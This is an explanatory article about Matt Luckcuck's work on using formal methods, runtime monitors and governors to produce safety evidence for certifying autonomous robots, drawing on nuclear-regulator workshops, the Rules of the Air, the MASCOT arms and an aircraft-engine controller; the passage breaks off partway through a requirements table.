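# Matt Luckcuck on formal methods in the regulation and certification of autonomous systems

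## Luckcuck's work and the gap he sees in existing standards

An autonomous system makes decisions without human intervention. Many are robots, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft or mechanical arms that plan how to cut up radioactive waste. If a mistake could kill someone, whoever wants to use the robot usually has to convince an authority that it is safe enough, with evidence about both its software and its hardware. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system should do and proving or checking that it does so. Matt Luckcuck, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, argues that formal methods can supply a good part of that evidence if engineers design the robot with the checks in mind.

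Luckcuck took his doctorate at the University of York. According to his University of Nottingham profile, he then worked as a research associate at Liverpool and later Manchester for the Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) Hub, a publicly funded research programme on robots for nuclear sites. He led the RAIN Hub's collaboration with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, and much of his work on regulation grew out of it. He then moved from Manchester to Maynooth University in Ireland, where he wrote formal requirements for the software that controls an aircraft engine, and later to Nottingham as an assistant professor. In 2019 he and Marie Farrell, a frequent co-author, founded the Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems workshop series. He and Mengwei Xu edited the *Proceedings of the Sixth International Workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*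 (2024), from the meeting held that November.

In Luckcuck's sense, a machine is autonomous only if it makes decisions itself. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it delays cleaning because someone is asleep. A thermostat switches the heating on by itself, but it makes no decision because somebody programmed that reaction in advance. Both examples come from RAIN Hub's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper that Luckcuck wrote with two academic colleagues and three ONR staff.

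### Regulators, certification and safety cases

A regulator is a public body with the legal power to decide whether an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this for Britain's nuclear industry. Its slides for robotics researchers and companies, *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), say that ONR is independent of government and oversees safety and security at 36 licensed sites, from working reactors to waste stores and defence facilities. Certification is the process by which such an authority accepts that a system meets the requirements for its use. Robots for the home or for care work have no strong certification requirements, as Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues point out in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), so their makers have to earn the public's trust in some other way.

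Nuclear operators must by law have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. ONR expects a clear trail through its claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is what the operator has to demonstrate, the evidence might be a test record or an analysis of the code, and the argument is the reason that evidence is enough. The operator must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In principle, this means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In practice, operators rarely do this calculation and instead show that they have followed established good practice and standards. This is a major problem for autonomous robots where nobody has yet established good practice.

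An invented example in the ONR slides shows where software usually ends up in such an argument. A crane lifts waste out of an old silo in which hydrogen can build up and ignite. Three independent protections guard against this: passive ventilation, a supply of argon gas, and a programmable limit on how deep the crane's grab can dig. ONR's staff put the ventilation in Class 1, where equipment should fail between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand of the times it is needed. They put the programmable limit in Class 3, where the range is one in ten to one in a hundred, because it is the most complex of the three. The software therefore carries only a modest safety claim. To support it, ONR asks for proof of excellent engineering throughout development and for a separate check of the finished software by people independent of the supplier. That check includes static analysis (examining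 the code without running it), and formal methods are one way to do this.

### What the formal techniques do

Testing a robot covers only some situations and assumes that the rest are similar, whereas model checking automatically checks that a property holds in every state of a model or program. The property might be that a laser never fires while the door is open. The model checker will find any sequence of events, however unlikely, that ends with the laser on and the door open, as long as the model includes those events. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) says the main attractions of model checking are that it is automatic and that the underlying idea is simple. Its main weakness is that the number of states multiplies as the model grows, until no computer can search them all.

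Theorem proving avoids that limit. The engineer builds a mathematical proof that the property must hold, usually with software that fills in many of the steps, and the proof can cover infinitely many states without checking them one by one. Luckcuck's example is a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles, in which the tool completed 85% of the steps automatically. He concedes that the technique is harder to learn than the others and that its results are harder to explain to people without mathematical training, which is a problem if a safety inspector has to accept the proof.

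When engineers apply either technique to a model before the robot starts work, they rely on assumptions about its surroundings. Luckcuck calls the difference between the world as modelled at design time and the world the robot meets in use the reality gap. Runtime verification addresses this gap with a small program called a monitor, which compares the running system, or its logs, with a formal specification of how it should behave and raises an alarm if they don't match. If the monitor can also block or correct the behaviour, the technique is called runtime enforcement. Monitoring uses memory and processing time, and it catches a problem only when the robot is already working or about to start.

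How much any of this can achieve depends on how the robot makes its decisions. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logical statements. These are laborious for people to write, but an engineer can read them and a model checker can explore their consequences. Machine learning systems learn from large amounts of data, often by statistical methods. They suit tasks such as recognising objects in a camera image, where nobody knows how to write the rules, but their decisions are much harder to inspect. Luckcuck expects many robots to need both approaches.

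### Where existing standards stop

Engineers building robots for hazardous environments already have standards for robots, electronics, control systems and safety-critical software. In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) do not want to replace these standards. They are concerned with the software that provides autonomy by deciding what to do next, for which the existing standards give little help. According to the RAIN Hub's third-year report, several bodies had written or were writing standards and recommendations for autonomy by 2021, but none had become the accepted standard in law or by custom.

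One way to address this is to use the rules that already bind people. Luckcuck and Farrell observe in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2020) that cars and aircraft have clear rules for their human operators. A traffic rule specifies what a driver must do in a recognisable situation, so it is a reasonable candidate for translation into logic. Rizaldi and colleagues did this for a subset of Germany's traffic rules on overtaking, and Webster and colleagues checked a pilotless aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air.

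Nuclear sites and spacecraft have no such rulebook, because one job there tends to differ so much from the next. Their regulators and agencies rely on general principles, which they can apply to a machine that nobody has seen before. Luckcuck and Farrell say these principles are difficult to formalise. They describe ONR's guides as "more descriptive than prescriptive", and add that as of July 2020 ONR had published nothing specific to autonomous systems. One of ONR's principles, for example, is that there should be multiple independent barriers against significant faults. An inspector can judge whether a plant has them, but the principle does not specify what a robot arm should do, so a model checker has no property to check until somebody works out what the principle means for a particular arm in a particular room.

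The *Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, which compares the nuclear industry with military and civil aviation, shipping and cars, found that ONR's rules set goals rather than methods and did not appear to be hindering the use of robots. Luckcuck and Farrell had a somewhat different concern, since a rule can allow an operator to install a robot without giving its programmer anything definite to prove. The review partly supports them by recommending that ONR and others draw up more prescriptive guidance for classifying robots by their degree of autonomy.

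Even when a developer has proved something about a system, the regulator has to accept the proof. In *Formally verifying autonomous systems*, an article about their workshop series, Luckcuck and Farrell say that regulators must understand what autonomy can and cannot do, and must be willing to accept the results of formal verification. Aerospace is ahead here, with a supplement on formal methods to its main software standard. Luckcuck and Farrell thought other industries were only beginning to discuss the subject. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, had found that regulators were often hesitant to suggest suitable methods and that developers had no guidelines for choosing one. The hesitation is understandable because regulators, as Luckcuck and colleagues note, care more about the evidence of safety than about the technique that produced it.

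### The workshops with the nuclear regulator

Luckcuck's account of what the nuclear industry thinks about autonomy is based largely on two workshops in Manchester. The first took place on 11 September 2018. Its organisers were the RAIN Hub, ONR, a research programme at York on assuring autonomy, and a national academic network on verification. ONR staff explained to operators, robotics developers and academics how they assess safety, and Michael Fisher, then at Liverpool, spoke about autonomy and uncertainty. According to the opening slides of RAIN Hub's *Workshop on the Future of Nuclear Robotics Safety Cases* (2018), the difficulty lay in certification and evidence rather than in building the robots. ONR concluded in its slides that robots could reduce the risk to workers, that any robot would have to be demonstrably safe, and that a framework for demonstrating this already existed.

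Luckcuck and Fisher organised the second workshop, on 12 April 2019, and Luckcuck wrote it up alone in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (2019). Six people from ONR attended, alongside nuclear operators, their suppliers, robotics companies and academics. Four organisations each brought a robot they were using or developing.

| Organisation | Robot | What it could do by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
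| UK Atomic Energy Authority | MASCOT, a pair of arms that copy an operator's movements inside a fusion reactor while it is switched off | Return to a home position |
| National Nuclear Laboratory | An arm with a laser for cutting radioactive material | Plan a cut between start and end points that the operator picks |
| Sellafield | An arm with a laser that cuts contaminated waste into pieces for a drum | Use a scan to plan the cuts, then carry them out from start to finish |
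| Atomic Weapons Establishment | An arm that handles radioactive material in a sealed box | Nothing; a person controls it throughout |

None of these robots is autonomous in any strong sense. The participants first discussed the hazards of each current robot, then in a second session imagined that it had become autonomous, without deciding how autonomous it would be. They therefore spoke about present-day robots from experience but made informed guesses about autonomy.

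In the first session, the groups mostly suggested physical remedies, such as sealed rooms, hardware interlocks, and ways to cut the power if a laser strayed. (The Sellafield design has a "fuse curtain" that does this.) As evidence, they mostly proposed demonstrations, such as hitting the containment with the arm to show that it survives, or simulating a planned movement. Luckcuck considers such demonstrations useful but limited, since each one shows a single set of possible behaviours. Simulations can be repeated many times with different settings, and even crude ones can work well. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a rough simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. Still, neither physical tests nor simulations are likely to cover everything the robot might do.

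Software barely came up, although even a remote-controlled arm depends on it. When it did, Luckcuck found that most nuclear operators made no safety claims for software by default and assumed it would fail. This is a sensible approach, because nobody needs to trust the program if the design stays safe however the program fails, and Luckcuck wants to keep the interlocks. He argues that sound software would add another layer of defence, and the workshop identified several reasons why the physical layers may not be enough. Engineers designed existing containment with human strength in mind, and a robot arm is stronger. If a robot breaks down inside a sealed area, people may have to go back into the place it was meant to keep them out of. The inside of a fusion reactor can also warp, so a robot with an outdated map could plan a path into the wall.

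The operators were also more cautious than the regulator required, at least on paper. Seven months earlier, ONR's staff had used the silo example to show how an operator could justify a safety claim for a programmable device. Luckcuck describes the obstacle as a mindset that safety must be hardwired, and thinks overcoming it will require a difficult change of culture.

Luckcuck also reports that people believed nuclear operators did not want autonomy and ONR would not readily permit it. He writes that this perceived stand-off seemed to have stalled even semi-autonomous systems until very recently. Neither belief fits well with the workshops, where operators presented robots with some semi-autonomous functions and ONR declared its support for robots that were demonstrably safe. But these beliefs could have held up investment even if they were mistaken, and if each side was waiting for the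 other, it was sensible to bring them together.

This evidence consists of attendees' views as one of the organisers recorded them, and people who give up a day to discuss nuclear robots are probably keener on them than their colleagues. Luckcuck does not say how many people attended in April 2019 or how many operators shared each view, so "most nuclear operators" may mean three or four organisations. The workshops cannot show how often operators rejected a design because of its software, or whether ONR had ever turned down an autonomous robot. They are better evidence of what specialists felt they lacked. The Autonomy and Verification Network, the research group that hosts the workshop's page, reports, among other outcomes, that good practice for autonomy was still developing, that the benefits of autonomy in the nuclear sector still needed justifying, and that a document of principles would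 help. The white paper of 2021 was the result.

### A contrast from space

Participants in a workshop on space robots, held in London on 1 February 2019, found almost the opposite problem. Luckcuck did not help organise the workshop, but he and Farrell describe it in their 2020 paper and put the attendance at 29, from universities and industry. Bradbury (2019), in *Space Security Scoping Workshop*, recalls that he and Farrell led the discussion, which covered cyber-security problems ranging from old code that is hard to update to dormant satellites that somebody might revive.

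Everyone in Britain's nuclear industry has to satisfy ONR, but participants in the space workshop said that organisations often disregard the European Space Agency's launch rules, and that satellites that do not meet them may still be launched. An international committee publishes security guidelines, but nobody seems to enforce them and they lack detail, particularly for autonomous missions. Some companies understood their security problems well, while others had not seriously considered them. The workshop has the same limits as the nuclear ones, and it dealt with security rather than safety. The comparison still helps to distinguish a strong regulator, which ensures that somebody asks for evidence, from precise rules, which specify what the evidence should establish. The nuclear industry had a strong regulator but no precise rules for autonomy, and the space industry was short of both.

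### What developers were supplying

In their 2019 survey of work on the formal specification and verification of robots, Luckcuck and his colleagues also wrote that developers of autonomous robots often give certification bodies too little evidence, or evidence in the wrong form. They had searched Google Scholar in May 2018, examined 156 papers and kept 63, but the statement about evidence rests on an earlier publication and is not a count from those 63 papers. It is an informed judgement about the field in the 2010s rather than a current assessment. Luckcuck returned to the subject as a co-author of *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025).

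In the developer survey for *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 41 people said whether their system had been through certification, and 24% said it had. The standards they named were NASA's, a set of US security guides, and an internal company standard. The percentage is rough with so few respondents, and it does not show whether the other systems needed certification or whether the evidence for the certified ones was good. Still, it suggests that many people who build autonomous systems have never had to put together evidence for an outside authority. Luckcuck's collaboration tried to help such people by involving the regulator, ONR, early. According to the RAIN Hub's report, ONR staff helped draft the white paper partly so that its recommendations would lead to evidence in a form the regulator can accept.

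## Designing an autonomous system so that it can be verified

Luckcuck and his colleagues want robot developers to choose an AI technique partly by how well others can check what it does, just as engineers who write software for car brakes choose a programming language partly by how well others can check programs written in it. Suppose two techniques could both decide which valve a robot should close next, but only one lets an inspector see the reason for each decision. The developer should give that advantage a lot of weight, even if the other technique is quicker to build.

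This advice comes from *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), the white paper that followed the workshops with ONR. Luckcuck wrote it with Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, both at Manchester, and Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles of ONR. They wrote it for developers, to supplement existing standards. It is not a regulation, and following it does not guarantee ONR's approval.

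In his March 2022 talk *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck summed up part of the advice as "Design for Verification". People should be able to examine an autonomous component, check that it behaves correctly, and understand its decisions without specialist training. He suggested that developers ask themselves, "How will you explain it to the regulator?"

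### What the white paper asks of developers

Several of the white paper's seven main recommendations apply before developers build anything. Developers should define every task and mission, including the ways it can fail, and make each requirement traceable to the finished robot. Their hazard assessment should also cover ethical hazards, such as hidden bias in training data or safety monitoring that turns into surveillance of workers, because these are hard to remove later.

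When building a robot, developers should consider both hardware and software. Radiation, for example, can damage a robot's insulation and lubricants as well as its electronics. Developers should also make the autonomous components as transparent and verifiable as possible. When they check the robot, they should combine several methods, use the strongest ones on the most important components, and continue checking while the robot operates.

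The design starts with ranking components by their importance to safety. Engineers usually call this criticality, but Luckcuck and his co-authors avoid the word because it means something else at a nuclear site. Suppose a robot arm has one program that limits its speed near people and another that compresses video for storage. The speed limiter is a good candidate for formal verification, while ordinary testing may be enough for the video compressor. The ranking makes formal methods more practical because engineers don't have to prove the whole robot correct.

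Symbolic AI should make the executive decisions, which determine what the robot does next. Luckcuck's usual example is a BDI agent, a decision-making program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a program might contain a rule that the robot never starts cutting while it believes the door is open. A model checker can explore the program's possible beliefs and find any that lead to a forbidden action. As Luckcuck points out, checking a human operator's decisions this way is almost impossible, so a company that replaces the operator with an opaque program wastes an opportunity to make those decisions verifiable.

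Developers should use machine learning only for tasks that need it, such as image recognition. Fisher and colleagues consider strong mathematical analysis essential for high-level choices, but concede that it may not be possible for tasks like image recognition. Developers can still estimate a neural network's worst-case error rate and test whether small changes to an image change the network's answer, for example whether altering a few pixels makes it classify a red traffic light as green.

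Developers should always put a governor between a learned component and the motors. The governor is a simpler, more analysable component that checks the learned component's output before it can affect the rest of the system. Developers may want to run the governor on separate hardware so that a single fault cannot disable both components. They should also avoid systems that keep learning after deployment, unless this is absolutely necessary, because verification results may no longer apply once a system has changed itself.

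Remote control should remain available as a backup, but the communication link then becomes part of the system that developers have to show is safe. Existing physical barriers should also stay, at least at first. Luckcuck and his co-authors suggest handing over tasks gradually, perhaps starting with a program that only recommends actions to a human operator. Developers should study how the operator does the job now, because safe working habits do not always appear in the manual.

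All of this is expert advice, and the authors did not compare robots built this way with others. Besides the work of writing rules, another drawback is that a robot that cannot learn while operating may do worse when its surroundings change.

### Five recipes for formal verification

Luckcuck's position paper of July 2021, which he wrote alone, contains five "recipes" for applying formal methods to particular parts of an autonomous system.

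| Recipe | What engineers check | When | What they assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive decisions | The decision-making program never chooses a forbidden action | Before use | They can inspect the program, and the sensors are correct |
| Controlling machine learning | A learned component's output stays within safe limits | During use | They can define those limits, and the governor can block the output |
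| Safety claims | The robot does what its safety documents promise | During use, sometimes also before | The monitor can observe the relevant behaviour and, for enforcement, intercept commands |
| Tasks and missions | Each task leaves things as the next one needs them | During design, sometimes also in use | The tasks have clear definitions |
| Logical barriers | The robot stays out of a forbidden area | Before use, during use, or both | The robot knows where it is and can stop in time |

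The assumption about sensors is a serious limitation. Engineers might prove that a driverless car always brakes when its camera software detects a pedestrian ahead. If the software misses the pedestrian, the car will drive on and the proof will still be valid. Luckcuck therefore suggests combining proofs about decisions with checks while the system is running.

His example of a governor deals with part of this problem. An image classifier may recognise pedestrians and bicycles reliably but have been trained on few images of people pushing a bicycle across the road. Its output may switch between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" when it encounters one. If the classifier hasn't settled on an answer within a set time, the governor makes the car slow down and prepare to stop. The governor doesn't have to determine which answer is right, so it can be much simpler than the classifier. However, a classifier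 that is consistently wrong would pass the check.

Luckcuck warns that a hand-written governor mostly moves the verification work to another piece of software. He prefers a governor that enforces a formal specification, which engineers can verify separately. The tool ROSMonitoring can drop messages sent between a robot's components if the messages break the specification. Another approach automatically generates a program, called a shield, from a safety property, and the shield overwrites unsafe actions.

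Engineers take the specification for safety claims from the robot's safety documents. A document might state that a laser cutter fires only when it points at a safe cutting zone. A monitor can check this during operation and, if the system's architecture lets the monitor intercept commands, stop the laser from firing. Some monitors use a model of the system to predict a violation and act before it happens.

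Engineers can begin work on tasks and missions on paper, by writing down what must be true before each task starts and what will be true when it ends. For example, a robot might have to pick up a radiation probe, take a reading and then turn a valve. It needs an empty gripper to turn the valve, but neither of the earlier tasks guarantees that it has put down the probe. If the engineers have stated these conditions formally, they can find this gap before they program the robot. They should also specify what the robot does if a task fails, such as moving to a safe position.

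A logical barrier is a software limit on where the robot may go, often placed slightly in front of a wall or fence. The software should stop the robot first, and the wall is there in case the software fails. Stopping the robot before the wall also makes it less likely that somebody will have to enter a hazardous area to free a robot stuck against it.

Engineers need the robot's stopping distance to place the barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m before it starts braking and another 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 m while braking, so the barrier must be at least 1 m from the wall. At 2 m/s, the same robot needs 1 + 2 = 3 m, so a barrier is valid only up to a stated speed. Any delay in the monitor adds to the stopping distance. At 1 m/s, an extra 0.2 s adds 0.2 m.

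Engineers can prove that a symbolic program never chooses to cross the barrier, but the robot might still cross it by accident. Luckcuck would therefore use both the proof and a monitor. He drew the recipes from published examples and his own research, and leaves implementing and refining them to future work. He says formal methods are "by no means, a panacea" and should be used alongside testing and simulation.

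### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

The white paper recommends combining these methods in an approach called corroborative verification. It comes from *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) by Webster, Western and colleagues, who included Fisher but not Luckcuck. Model checking covers the most cases, physical experiments are the most realistic, and simulation lies in between. If their results differ, engineers look for the mistake and correct the model, the simulator or their statement of the requirement.

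Webster and colleagues tried this with BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands over parts to a person assembling a table. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for factory use and 60% for research.

The model checker initially gave a success rate of almost 100%. The simulated robot succeeded in only 80 of 100 attempts, mainly because it often dropped the object, which the formal model had not allowed for. The researchers then ran 100 handovers with ten volunteers and the real robot, and 88 succeeded. After they adjusted the simulator to match the failures in these trials, its success rate was 87.8% over 500 runs.

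The formal model was harder to correct. Adding the measured sensor error rates made almost no difference, because the modelled robot could keep taking readings until all its sensors agreed. But the researchers had measured errors per handover, not per reading. When they allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the success rate fell to 90%. Adding dropped objects and a rare software crash lowered it to 88%.

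Anyone relying on the original formal result would therefore have approved the robot for factory use when it did not meet the target. The model checker worked correctly, but the model it checked was wrong. The experiments never triggered the software crash, which occurred once in the 500 simulated runs. They also could not show whether the robot would wrongly let go when somebody was not ready, because every volunteer was ready to take the object.

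The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tuned both the simulator and the formal model with data from the same experiments. The model checker calculated a probability of 1 that the robot would not hand the object to someone who was not ready. But this result depended on the assumption that the sensors never wrongly reported a person as ready, and the experiments could not provide a rate for that error. The main benefit of combining the methods was finding mistakes that each would have missed by itself.

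Crude simulations can help with this too, as the study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues suggested. *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, from LAAS, the French laboratory involved in that study, describes a later experiment with Oz, a farm robot. The simulated tests reproduced most of the failures seen in the field and revealed a new one, which the manufacturer confirmed. But both studies involved mobile robots, and BERT 2's simulated grip suggests that handling objects may be harder to simulate well.

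### Robots that learn their decisions

Luckcuck's design advice depends on keeping machine learning separate from executive decisions, but many capable robots now use learned models to make those decisions too. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" and directly produces the robot's movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these models as often being black boxes that lack the formal safety guarantees needed for real-world use. They have no explicit rules for a model checker to explore. A developer who rejects them for this reason may build a robot that is easy to verify but cannot do the job.

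A governor offers a possible compromise. Robotics researchers usually call such a governor a safety filter, and Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built one for a learned model that controls a robot arm. Their filter uses sensor data to map the space around the arm and calculates a safety value, *h*, which is positive in free space and zero at the surface of an obstacle. It then changes the model's proposed movement as little as possible to satisfy the condition d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α is a positive constant. The maximum speed at which the arm may approach an obstacle therefore falls as it gets closer, reaching zero at the surface. This condition acts as a logical barrier around every obstacle, which the software updates as things move.

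In 1,600 simulated runs, the filter increased the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, without retraining the model. The overall success rate also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%. But on the tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5% to 39%. In some failures, the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

These results support Luckcuck's idea that engineers can make an opaque component safer without understanding how it works. But the mathematical guarantee holds only if the sensors never underestimate the space that obstacles occupy. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the filter cannot protect against obstacles that the sensors miss or that move too fast, or against objects that slip substantially in the gripper.

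The collision rate was 76.9% without the filter and 8.8% with it, so the filter failed in roughly one in nine of the runs where it was needed. That narrowly misses even the one-in-ten limit for Class 3 equipment in ONR's silo example. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the way and the simulator's treatment of contact caused some of the collisions. It still suggests that a nuclear operator would also need other protections.

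Blocking an unsafe movement can also cause trouble later in the task, because the filter may push the robot into a position that never appeared in the model's training data, where the model's next movements are unreliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training models on demonstrations that completed the same task by different routes. With a real robot arm and a safety filter, up to 90% of runs were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for models with ordinary training. Developers may therefore have to plan the governor and the training together, rather than adding a governor to a finished model.

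A monitor can also be too slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a monitor's delay in diagnosing a fault may lead to the collision the monitor was meant to prevent. More sophisticated checks can detect more kinds of danger, but they tend to take longer, and the robot keeps moving while they run.

It may also be hard to specify what the governor should enforce. Getting too close to an obstacle is fairly easy to define, but many other dangers are not. For example, a robot sorting nuclear waste could put two chemically incompatible items in the same drum without touching anything it should avoid. A governor could forbid the combination, but it would have to identify the items, and for that it might depend on the same learned vision system it was supposed to check.

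Changing what a safety filter enforces usually means redesigning or retraining it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores whether a single learned filter could follow safety limits stated in ordinary language. This could make limits like the one on incompatible waste easier to express, but the governor would then be another learned model that is hard to analyse. Governors are most convincing where engineers can measure the danger directly, as with speed, force or distance. Where the danger lies in the decision itself, these studies do not replace Luckcuck's advice to leave that decision to a program that people can inspect.

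## Turning rules and safety documents into evidence

Once a readable program makes a robot's decisions, engineers need requirements to check it against. Rulebooks and safety documents contain these requirements, but in English. To turn an English sentence into evidence, engineers decide what it means for their machine and write that meaning as a formal property. They check the design or program against the property, monitor the same property while the machine works, and keep a record linking the sentence to every result. This traceability lets an inspector find the check that covers a rule, or the rule behind a failed check. Luckcuck and his collaborators have worked through different parts of this process for aircraft, nuclear robots and engines.

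### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The manufacturer of an ordinary aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot, because it can assume a qualified crew will fly the plane. If software replaces the crew, the manufacturer has to show that the software makes acceptable decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried to do this for three of the UK's Rules of the Air. Luckcuck was not involved, but he uses the study as an example of how to check a robot's decisions.

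One of the rules covers two aircraft that are approaching head-on, or nearly so, and are in danger of colliding. It requires that "each shall alter its course to the right". In temporal logic, which has symbols for time, the researchers wrote:

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

The square, □, means "at all future moments", and the arrow, ⇒, means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". The term objectIsApproaching is true while the sensor software reports something coming head-on, and direction = Right is true while the control program has set a right turn. The formula therefore requires the program to choose a right turn whenever something is approaching head-on. If the square came after the arrow, the formula would mean that if something is approaching now, the aircraft must turn right forever.

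The formula is simpler than the English because it has no separate test for danger of collision and applies to only one of the two aircraft. Another rule tells aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. This conflicts with the head-on rule if something is approaching, so the researchers added a condition that nothing is approaching. The sentence they quote from the rulebook has no such exception. They also used one term, toldOtherwise, for everything that could permit a right turn, including ground signals and instructions from a controller. These choices are sensible, but they are interpretations that a regulator would have to agree with.

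The researchers first checked a simple model of the aircraft's control system. Its sensor and navigation components could send alerts at any moment, so the model checker explored many possible orders of events. The model satisfied all three rules, including one against taxiing without permission, and each check took milliseconds.

They then wrote the decision-making program as a BDI agent with 44 plans and checked the program itself. The head-on rule became:

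□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right)))

Here exec is the agent's name and B means that the agent believes what follows. The agent also obeyed the rules, but each check now took minutes or hours. To see whether the model checker would catch a typical programming mistake, the researchers removed the priority that the agent gave to avoiding collisions. The model checker found that, near an aerodrome, the agent then began turning right to avoid an object but turned left again to follow its route.

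Pilots sometimes have to break a rule to stay safe. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. Pilots call this kind of judgement airmanship. The researchers changed the agent so that it turned left in this situation. The original property no longer described what they wanted, so they replaced it with three properties, for an aircraft that intends to turn left, one that intends to turn right, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three.

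This is good evidence that engineers can check a decision-making program against some real rules. But the Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and the researchers deliberately chose clear rules without specific heights or distances. They also did not model how the aircraft flies. They describe compliance with the rules as one piece of evidence for certification, which would also need evidence about the sensors, engines and flight controls.

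### A robot's safety design as its monitor

Nuclear sites have no equivalent of the Rules of the Air, but they have safety documents for particular machines. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2020) started from the safety design for an upgrade to MASCOT, the pair of arms used inside a fusion reactor. These remote arms copy a second pair that the operator moves by hand. The upgrade would let the remote arms do some repetitive jobs autonomously, but the hand-operated pair would then move too and could hit the operator.

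The safety design therefore has two modes, hands-on and autonomous. Pressing a foot pedal puts MASCOT into hands-on mode. The speed limit in autonomous mode is half the limit in hands-on mode. One component tracks the mode, and another stops the arms if they exceed the limit for that mode.

Luckcuck translated the design by hand into Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that describes a system as processes that perform events in a certain order and sometimes wait for each other. For example, the design contains the instruction "Initiate a Protective Stop if the speed threshold is exceeded". For autonomous mode, this becomes:

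speed?s : AutonomousUnSafeSpeeds → protective_stop

The event speed carries a measurement, and ?s stores it as s. The part after the colon limits s to speeds too high for autonomous mode. The single arrow means "and then", so the next event must be a protective stop.

While debugging the model with the FDR model checker, Luckcuck found a gap in the design. Suppose the arms move too fast in autonomous mode, and the operator presses the pedal before the speed monitor can stop them. MASCOT then starts switching to hands-on mode, where the speed limit is twice as high. In the model, the two components then wait for each other forever. The MASCOT team confirmed that this was wrong and that the speed monitor should take priority. Luckcuck added this priority to the model, which then had 321 states, and checked it against the safety requirements in the document.

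He then used the same model for runtime verification. His tool, Varanus, translates events from the robot into CSP events and uses FDR to check whether the model allows them in that order. Reusing the model saves work and avoids the risk that a separately written monitor will differ from the design that engineers checked.

The upgraded MASCOT was still in development, so Luckcuck tested Varanus on event sequences he built from old logs and conversations with the team. In two of them, the arms exceeded the speed limit and tried to continue, and Varanus rejected both. It checked each sequence from a file in 0.16 seconds or less. Live monitoring was too slow because FDR had to recheck the whole sequence after every event. One sequence that took 0.15 seconds to check from a file took 6.8 seconds live.

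Varanus has since become much faster. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, measured an average of 0.19 milliseconds per event for a rover inspecting a simulated nuclear waste store. They also added a component that predicts what must happen later. If the rover measures high radiation, it has to return to the entrance and abort its mission. The monitor can then predict the mission's failure two events before the rover aborts, which gives an operator some time to make a new plan.

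These predictions hold only if the rover continues to behave as the model describes, so they miss failures that the model leaves out, such as a broken wheel or a faulty sensor. They can also be slow. In a stress test with 200 densely connected states, prediction took about 0.7 seconds per event, after more than six minutes of preparation. The basic check still took less than a millisecond.

The MASCOT study is most convincing as an example of how to find mistakes in a safety document. It provides less evidence about monitoring, because nobody had yet connected Varanus to the upgraded robot. Outsiders can read the model, but they will find it hard to judge whether it matches the design, which is confidential. Luckcuck made several simplifications that someone with access to both should check. For example, he replaced the speeds of three joints on each remote arm with a single measurement.

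### Requirements for an aircraft engine

The engine study focuses most on traceability. The engine's controller is conventional software that regulates things like thrust and fuel in response to sensors and the pilot's commands. It also changes mode to prevent a stall, but its programmers decided all these reactions in advance. By Luckcuck's definition it is no more autonomous than a thermostat, so we can learn about the method from this study, but not about autonomy.

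In *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021), Luckcuck, Farrell, Oisín Sheridan and Rosemary Monahan began with 14 English requirements and 20 test cases from an industrial partner. They used FRET, a free NASA tool in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. Each sentence has fixed places for the conditions, component, timing and required response, so the tool can translate it into temporal logic automatically.

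The table follows one requirement from the original English to the design.

| Record | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement UC5_R_1, in English | If sensors are faulty while the controller is following the pilot's commands, it must still meet its control objectives |
| UC5_R_1, in FRETISH | if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives) |
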